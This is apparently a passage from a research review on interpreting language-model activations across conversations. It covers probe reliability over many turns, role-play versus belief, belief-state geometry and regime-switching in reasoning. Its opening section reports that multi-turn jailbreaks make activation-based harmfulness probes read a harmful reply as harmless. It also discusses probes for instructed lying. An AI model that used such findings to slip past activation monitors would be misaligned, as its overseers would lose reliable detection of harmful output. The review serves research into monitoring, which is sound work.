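Another way to isolate the effect of context is to keep the text the probe reads the same. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with extra training against harmful requests. They trained small neural networks as probes on the tokens of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless replies from single-turn exchanges. The probes classified 99.7 and 99.9 percent of the test tokens correctly.

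The researchers then took five longer conversations that ended in a harmful reply. They measured the share of that reply's tokens that the probe classed as harmful, first with only the last turn in context, then with the last two, and so on back to the beginning. The share tended to fall as they included more of the conversation, usually most sharply when they added the second-to-last turn. With the whole conversation in context, the reply's tokens were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones.

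The reply's words never changed, so the context must have caused the fall in the readings. The model may have represented the reply as less harmful, or the probe may have misread vectors unlike those in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they can't tell how much the probes capture harmfulness and how much they capture some other difference between short and long conversations. All five conversations had got past the model's safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unrelated conversation of the same length would also have lowered the readings. The test accuracies may also be inflated, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by reply.

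One of their checks bears on the role-play explanation. When they put all the earlier turns into a single user message, the readings barely changed, so the markers showing which words were the model's own had little effect. If the model took on a role only when it appeared as the author of the earlier replies, removing those markers should have mattered more. But a transcript inside one message still reads as a dialogue, so the model could pick up a role from it.

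### Training a new probe on later turns

Neither of these studies trained a probe on the later turns of ordinary conversations. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) probed for a different property, whether a request contains enough information to answer. They trained probes on single questions and applied them unchanged to 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement per turn. A fixed rule determined the turn at which the model had enough information.

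In three of the four models, the old probes had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, so some of them ranked cases in the wrong order more often than not. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.925 to 0.935, with whole conversations held out for testing. The new probes' directions lay 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the old ones.

The property is still readable, but not along the old directions, which suggests a change of meaning. However, the new probes may detect how much the user has said rather than a judgment by the model that it has enough information. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages did nearly as well as the new probes, with an AUROC of 0.91, and using only how far through the conversation each turn came gave 0.934. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn number, the new probes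 averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the word-based classifier scored 0.79. The tasks also differed between the single questions and the conversations, so the old probes' failure can't be attributed to the number of turns alone.

The old probes' failure still matters in practice, because using them to decide when the model should stop asking questions would have stopped it too early in 74 to 98 percent of conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* likewise reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn data.

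### A role, a belief or a misreading

Lampinen and colleagues favor the view that the readings follow the role the model is playing. The swings during the two-sided argument fit this view, since a lasting change in what the model treats as true should not reverse with every message. But the speed of the swings alone can't rule out a change in belief, because the model would also compute any new belief from the context, and further text could change it just as quickly. In practice, a new belief differs from a role in whether the model relies on the claim outside the role and defends it when someone objects.

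Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters such as Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They applied a truth probe to false claims that people of the character's time believed. With just a system prompt, the model identified as the character every time, but the probe still scored these claims close to other falsehoods. Further training on in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When the researchers presented such a claim as the trained model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended the claim only 14 percent of the time, often backing down while staying in character.

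Other kinds of training produced larger changes. After training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave well beyond medicine, the probe's score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. That model also defended 56 percent of the false claims in a wider test set. The probe can therefore register a larger change than ordinary role-play produced.

This seems to conflict with the flips in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues take readings from claims in a user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues take them from answers in the model's own voice, which are more likely to fit a role. Where the claim appears probably isn't the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with a method that puts the claim in the model's turn. A prompt that names a character also differs from a long conversation in which the model has already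 argued for the claims in question. Applying both methods to the same conversations would show which difference matters.

A direction can also keep its meaning if that meaning is relative to the role the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose. For the default assistant, replies that carried out harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When the model was prompted to play an evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. With a probe on a separate text encoder that read the same words, the difference did not change sign.

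If this direction were named "harmlessness", its meaning would seem to have reversed, but if it were named "what the current character prefers", it would seem to have kept its meaning while the state changed. The steering results support the second name. Pushing one task's tokens along the direction and the other's against it moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six characters. The name is still approximate, since the scores correlated at only 0.24 with the evil character's actual preferences. Steering did not have this effect in a larger Qwen model, and the probe did not transfer to a version of that model trained to be sadistic.

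The meaning of a direction can also change within a single step of computation. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. A probe could separate true statements from false ones in both conditions. In the early layers, the direction from false to true was nearly the same in both conditions, but from about layer 9 the direction in the lying condition turned away from the other until the two were almost opposite. The researchers kept only trials in which the model followed the instruction, so a true statement always led to the answer "False" in the lying condition. The late layers may therefore encode the model's upcoming answer more than the truth of the statement.

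Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This shifted both the answers and the direction, while copying randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. A reversed reading from a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the model no longer represents what is true.

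### Methods that treat every token alike

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the problem goes beyond individual probes, because common interpretability methods neglect time. Their main target is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that

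P(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ) = P(*z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is the set of active features at token *t* and every factor has the same form. The assumption is that the features at one token carry no information about those at the next, and that later tokens need no more features than earlier ones.

Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two language models and found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states grew steadily along the text, and that the correlations between tokens depended on their position in it. The vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current one. Some of that is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's vectors, would account for about 22 percent.

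Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. They tested it on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. In a two-dimensional map, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through a conversation, while ordinary sparse autoencoders gave jagged paths. Most of those excerpts contained only one turn, so the test provides little evidence about turn ten. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their method still assumes the new parts are independent over time, which need not be true. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) criticizes existing methods on the same grounds and proposes another remedy, an extra training term that encourages high-level features to stay active across neighboring tokens.

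The measurements show that activations have structure over time, but not that any particular direction changes its meaning. For example, a feature for the topic of a conversation could stay active for hundreds of tokens, and so be highly predictable, while meaning the same thing throughout. To detect a change in meaning, researchers need to know independently what the reading along a direction should be at each turn.

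### Telling the explanations apart

General facts can supply that knowledge for a factuality probe, because their correct answers don't depend on the conversation. Together with steering and direct challenges, they lead to different predictions for a topic whose readings have flipped by turn ten:

| Test at turn ten | Role-play | Changed belief | Probe outside its training range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
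| Read general facts with the old probe | still correct | still correct | often wrong |
| Train a new probe on general facts, then read the topic | still flipped | still flipped | correct again |
| Ask the model to drop the role and reconsider | original answer returns | new answer remains | no clear prediction |
| Steer along the old direction | same effect as at turn one | same effect as at turn one | weaker or reversed effect |

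The results for Gemma support different explanations. Readings for general facts stayed stable, which is evidence against the probe having simply stopped working, and the partial recovery after the model criticized itself suggests role-play. But steering had the reverse effect after the chakras conversation, as would be expected if the direction had changed its meaning. The steering and the readings used different tokens, so both results could be correct, each for its own token position.

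Researchers would have to train the new probe in the second row on general facts, not on the topic. If they trained it on chakra questions labeled with the correct answers, it could learn the flipped direction and score perfectly under any of the explanations. They would also need to train two probes on separate halves of the data at each turn, because the angle between a turn-one and a turn-ten probe means little unless it exceeds the angle between two probes from the same turn.

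Experiments that steer the model at different turns should also hold constant the question, the token position and the size of the push relative to the typical activation vector, so that only the preceding conversation varies. Steering in a random direction at each turn would show whether the model has merely become easier to disturb.

Such designs need a lot of data. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise. The experimenters trained a probe at every layer and turn, and also swapped activations between matched conversations. They caution that the individual accuracies are very uncertain because each part of the data had only about 9 to 11 examples per class.

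For refusal, researchers could replace the general facts with a fixed set of requests, some that the model reliably refuses and some that it reliably answers. At each turn, they could add one of these requests to a copy of the conversation, record the hidden state and label the reply, as Ding and colleagues did with personal questions. If the replies stay the same while the probe's scores drift, the probe needs recalibrating at that turn. If the probe still separates refusals from other replies, a fall in its score during the real conversation is better evidence that the model has changed.

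## Searching activations for states without behavioral labels

Even if researchers recalibrate a probe at every turn, it still depends on labels that someone chose. If they train it on refusals and compliance, it will divide the hidden states into those two classes whether or not the states form two separate groups. Researchers can instead leave out the labels and check whether hidden states fall into separate groups or regimes on their own. The clearest results come from very small networks, because researchers can train them on data from a process whose states they know.

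### A belief instead of a switch

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a hidden Markov model called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, one for each letter. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter for its new state with probability 0.85 or one of the other two letters, each with probability 0.075. The transformer received up to ten letters at a time, but never the states, and was trained only to predict the next letter.

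One might expect such a network to develop an internal switch with three settings. But the letters don't reveal the state with certainty, so the best possible predictor has to keep a probability for each state. This set of probabilities is the belief state. After each letter, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(state *j* now) ∝ P(letter | *j*) × Σ P(state *i* before) × P(*i* → *j*), where the sum runs over all states *i*.

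A version with only two states, A and B, shows how this works. The process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and emits the matching letter with probability 0.85. An observer who has seen nothing yet gives each state a probability of 0.5, then sees the letters A and B:

| Moment | Calculation | Probability of state A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the letter A | 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) | 0.85 |
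| After the process may have moved | 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 | 0.78 |
| After the letter B | 0.78 × 0.15 / (0.78 × 0.15 + 0.22 × 0.85) | 0.38 |

If the observer had seen a long run of As before the B, the probability of state A would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 after the B. The observer would still favor state A, whereas it favors state B in the other case, even though the last two letters are the same in both.

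With two states, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the center for equal probabilities. The beliefs Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside this triangle.

Shai and colleagues ran every possible sequence through the trained network and calculated the correct belief for each. They fitted a linear map from the final layer's 64-number hidden states to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even when fitted to a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every hidden state to the center of the triangle, so the fitting method did not create the pattern.

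The process that generated the data had three discrete states, but the network's hidden states varied by degrees between them. A clustering program set to find three groups would still return three, by dividing the triangle of beliefs into pieces. Each piece would contain many beliefs, so the sequence of pieces would generally not be a first-order Markov chain, even though the sequence of beliefs is one.

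Mess3 cannot show whether the network tracks the states or only the probabilities of the next letter, because each determines the other. The researchers therefore trained another network on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The match appeared only when the researchers combined the hidden states from all layers. They ran no interventions, so the experiments show that beliefs can be read from the network but not that it computes them by Bayes' rule.

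### From toy networks to pretrained models

Large language models can predict such processes without special training. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 different hidden Markov models. As the sequences got longer, the models' accuracy approached the theoretical optimum, most reliably when the process was fairly predictable and its earlier states soon stopped affecting it. But in those conditions, a predictor that uses only the last few symbols is also nearly optimal, so high accuracy is weak evidence of an internal belief about the hidden state.

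*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of six open models on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. The models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. From then on, linear probes recovered the belief states with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more information about the belief states than the next-letter probabilities contained.

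Balcells and colleagues also tested whether changing the encoded belief would change the models' predictions. At the last ten positions, they replaced the belief encoded in the hidden state with a different one. The predictions shifted toward those implied by the new belief, and inserting a random belief did not produce this shift. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could still come from the part of the belief that determines the next letter. The *R*² values may also be less impressive than they look, because in three of the four example processes, beliefs were surprisingly readable even from sequences with little or no memory.

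*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives further reason not to equate a belief that can be read from a model's activations with a particular computation. Dai, Gao and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with several known prediction algorithms, and no single algorithm matched the models in all 75 settings. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost equaled those of a linear predictor that uses the last eight. In the pretrained models, they found usable information in early layers that later layers bypassed.

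Strings of letters are also very different from ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. At each token, a Markov chain kept the current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbor on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A probe recovered the correct belief about the active direction with an *R*² of at most 0.49. In a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of to a neighbor, the *R*² was 0.41. Most of the result therefore came from recognizing the current direction, and at most a small part came from learning the order of the ring.

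Jerpelea also found a source of error that applies to the study of conversations. The average hidden states for the eight directions formed a ring in the correct order, but switches between directions could have produced this pattern. Just after a switch, hidden states may still carry traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbor, and this alone would pull neighboring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions. Weaker evidence of the ring remained, because a circle in the true order fitted the averages better than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

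The same thing could happen with wavering. If wavering replies usually come after refusals and before compliance, traces of earlier turns could put the three averages in the order refuse, waver, comply, even if the model represents wavering in a quite different way. Comparing only opening replies would avoid this.

### What a belief could mean for wavering

If a chat model tracks something like a belief about whether the conversation calls for refusal, wavering does not require a third internal state in addition to refusal and compliance. The hidden states could lie anywhere between those two, and a label such as "waver" would cover an arbitrary range in the middle, which fits the reading of wavering as a midpoint on a continuum.

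An intermediate belief could produce the mixture described earlier, with outright refusals in some samples and full compliance in others, rather than hedged replies. To hedge, the model would also need to have learned that hedging is a suitable response to uncertainty.

The analogy with chat models is unproven. In Mess3, the three states belong to the process that writes the letters, and the network only estimates which one the process is in. The counterpart in a conversation might be the kind of assistant that appears to be speaking, such as a guarded or a yielding one. But nobody knows the true process behind conversations, so researchers cannot calculate the correct belief at each turn and check whether the model's activations encode it. Shai and colleagues point out that beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold them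 only in compressed form. Developers also train chat models further to give replies that people or graders prefer, so an argument about optimal prediction may no longer apply.

The closest evidence from ordinary text comes from stories. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate a story after each sentence on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. They separately recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each sentence, without the rating question. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted the ratings well. The distances between the six emotions in the hidden states correlated at 0.92 with the distances in the ratings, and both the hidden states and the ratings changed smoothly over a story.

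The behavioral ratings may vary smoothly partly because the researchers calculated each one as an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number. A model that put all its probability on 5 would get the same score as one that split it evenly between 0 and 10. The stories show that graded quantities can be decoded from hidden states during ordinary reading, but an intermediate rating could reflect either a moderate judgment or a split between high and low ones.

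### Switching models of written reasoning

Other researchers have looked for discrete regimes in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Their main tool, a switching linear model, assumes that a reduced version of the hidden state, *z*, changes from one sentence to the next by

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₛ*z*ₜ + *b*ₛ + noise,

where *s* is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix *A* and offset *b*, and the regimes follow a first-order Markov chain. This is a hidden Markov model whose outputs are activations instead of labels.

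In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) applied this method to about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence and reduced it to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next hidden state with an *R*² of 0.51, but its errors fell into several clusters, and standard information criteria suggested four regimes. In a comparison using the same 40 dimensions throughout, *R*² was 0.74 with four regimes and 0.58 with one.

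Regimes therefore improved prediction, but something other than regime switching may have caused the clumps. If the researchers pooled the errors of eight models on several tasks, differences between models or tasks could produce clumps even if no model ever switched regimes. The fitted dynamics were also at least partly specific to a model. Dynamics learned from Llama-2-70B on a set of math problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task, but 0.48 on Mistral-7B's solutions to the same kind of problem. The traces averaged only about four transitions each, so they contain little information about how long a regime lasts.

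Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, carried out a more extensive search. They compared four base models with versions trained to reason at length, using three sets of math problems and one of questions from many subjects. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They split each written solution into sentences and recorded the hidden state at each sentence's last token.
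2. They trained an encoder called CEBRA to compress the hidden states. It learns to place neighboring sentences of a solution close together, and to separate them from distant sentences and from other solutions.
3. They fitted a switching linear model to the compressed vectors. The fitting method, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating the regime of each sentence and updating the rule for each regime.
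4. They repeated the fit with different numbers of regimes and chose the number with the best Bayesian information criterion.

Averaged over the four sets of problems, the results were:

| Model | Effective regimes, base | Effective regimes, reasoning | Chance of staying, base | Chance of staying, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
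| Qwen-14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The effective number of regimes accounts for how evenly the model uses them. The chance of staying in the same regime rose clearly only in Llama and the largest Qwen model, so the averages give mixed support to the title's claim about persistence.

These averages are hard to compare because the number of regimes differs. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into several identical copies can lower the chance of staying in a regime without changing how well the model fits. Their comparison with the number fixed at five is more informative. On problems that both versions solved, the average run in one regime lasted 2.2 sentences in the base Qwen-1.5B and 4.7 in its reasoning version. For Qwen-14B, the averages were 2.9 and 8.7. Differences in correctness can't explain these longer runs, but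 models trained to reason usually write much longer solutions. If each stage takes more sentences, runs will be longer even if the model goes through the same stages, and none of the controls adjusts for length.

### Do the regimes belong to the network?

The encoder learns to place neighboring sentences close together, so it could create persistence by itself. To check this, Harrasse and colleagues trained it on random pairs of nonadjacent sentences from the same solution. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average chance of staying in a regime fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in the base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 in the reasoning models. Training on neighboring sentences therefore explains some of the persistence in base models but little in reasoning models.

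In another control, they shuffled the sentences within each solution before fitting the regimes. On one set of math problems, the average run of consecutive sentences in one regime fell from 8.0 to 3.0 for the reasoning version of Qwen-14B, and the switching model's advantage over a single linear rule turned negative. The negative values are odd, because a switching model can match a single rule by using it in every regime, so it should fit its training data about as well.

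The shuffled runs confirm that order matters, but order would matter even without discrete regimes. If the hidden state drifted smoothly from the start of a solution to its end, a switching model would still cut the path into a few pieces, each lasting many sentences, and shuffling would break them up. If the path were curved, the information criterion would also tend to favor several regimes, because approximating a curve takes several straight pieces.

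Harrasse and colleagues used a two-step Chapman-Kolmogorov check to test whether the regimes form a first-order chain. They divided the difference between the predicted and observed matrices by the size of the observed one, and this relative error was usually smaller in reasoning models than in shuffled sequences. But a shuffled sequence is also a first-order chain, one with no memory, so it should pass the check apart from sampling error. The real sequences have an advantage because persistence makes the observed two-step matrix larger. With four equally common regimes, its size is 1 if there is no persistence and 1.37 if the chance of staying is 0.8, so the same absolute error gives a relative error 27 percent smaller.

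Another problem is that the fitting method assumes a first-order chain when it assigns regimes to sentences. When a hidden state is ambiguous, the transition matrix can determine the assignment, so the decoded regimes may look first-order partly because of the method. The same problem affects the study's other test, in which a first-order chain usually scored better than a second-order one. The researchers could address it by assigning each sentence to a regime from its own hidden state alone. They could also run the whole procedure on artificial data with a longer memory to see whether the tests detect it.

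They also shuffled the regime labels while keeping each regime's rule fixed, and the predictions became much worse. This tests the fitted model, not the network. For example, the smooth curve *y* = *x*² between −1 and 1 can be fitted with one line for negative *x* and another for positive *x*. At *x* = 1, where the true value is 1, the line for positive *x* predicts 0.83 and the other predicts −1.17, so swapping the lines makes the prediction much worse even though the curve has no states.

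Only one experiment tests the network directly, by using regime transitions from reasoning models to steer base models. Every 20 tokens, the software found the regime closest to the base model's hidden state, looked up the regime most likely to come next in the reasoning model, and pushed the hidden state in the corresponding direction. The researchers tried this on problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts. With steering and eight new attempts, Qwen-1.5B solved 60 percent of these problems in one set and 22 to 24 percent in two others, while Llama-8B solved 28 to 46 percent.

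The unsteered models' comparison score is zero only because the researchers selected problems that those models had failed. Some of these failures must have been bad luck. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 66 percent chance of failing eight times in a row. After those failures, it still has a 34 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in eight new attempts. The results include no new unsteered attempts and no steering in a random direction, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the regimes.

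The transplant may also have done something other than import a sequence of reasoning stages. In a persistent chain, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so much of the steering would have pushed the base model to stay in the regime it was already in. The intervention also acted on the models' final layers. If it changed those layers' output, it could influence the rest of the solution only by changing the model's choice of one token in 20.

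Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to decide which partly written solutions to abandon. Their method beat a majority vote over several solutions in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. This suggests that the activations help predict success. However, the scoring rule combined the regimes with other measures, and the procedure generated extra solutions, so it is unknown how much the regimes contributed.

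### Comparing regimes with labels

In the same study's one comparison between regimes and labels from text, a judge model assigned each sentence to a stage of reasoning, such as planning, computing or checking. In Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78 percent of the material labeled as managing uncertainty and 68 percent of that labeled as self-checking. Planning and problem setup were spread more widely across regimes. These percentages need to be compared with the regime's share of all the text, because a regime that covered most of a solution would contain most of every stage. As with refusals, stock phrases could also explain part of the match.

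Carson and Reisizadeh studied states closer to refusing, wavering and complying. They inserted misinformation into reasoning by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and after each sentence they measured how strongly the model affirmed the false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. The researchers then used a switching model with three regimes, which they describe as factual, uncertain and misinformed, to predict whether the language model would finally accept the claim. Its accuracy was 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma.

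The researchers chose three regimes after looking at the scores, so this was not a search without labels. The clustering is also weak evidence for discrete states, because the score is a probability and can appear to switch abruptly while the log-odds change gradually, as in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. If the log-odds were spread evenly between −10 and 10, only 14 percent of the scores would fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

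All of these regimes describe sentences within one piece of reasoning, and Harrasse and colleagues limit their claims to written reasoning. Conversations differ because a user's message comes between one reply and the next. Work on whole dialogues has a different aim than finding regimes. *Latent-IM* (2026) used a speech model's activations to choose the next move in task-oriented dialogues, such as whether to end its turn, and did better on three datasets than methods that read the transcript.

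No published study appears to have fitted regimes to activations across chat turns without using labels, then compared those regimes with behavioral labels such as refusing and complying. Such a study would have to include the user's latest message in the switching model, because otherwise a change of subject could be mistaken for a change of regime. It would also need to compare the switching model with a smooth, nonlinear predictor to test whether discrete regimes improve prediction. Researchers could then check on held-out conversations whether regimes and labels change at the same turns.

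The amount of data is a practical obstacle. A switching model with three regimes in 40 dimensions has 7,386 parameters for its transitions and rules, before including the user's messages. A ten-turn conversation provides only nine transitions. Reducing the hidden states to five dimensions would cut the number of parameters to 141, but could discard the differences that separate a refusal from a wavering reply.
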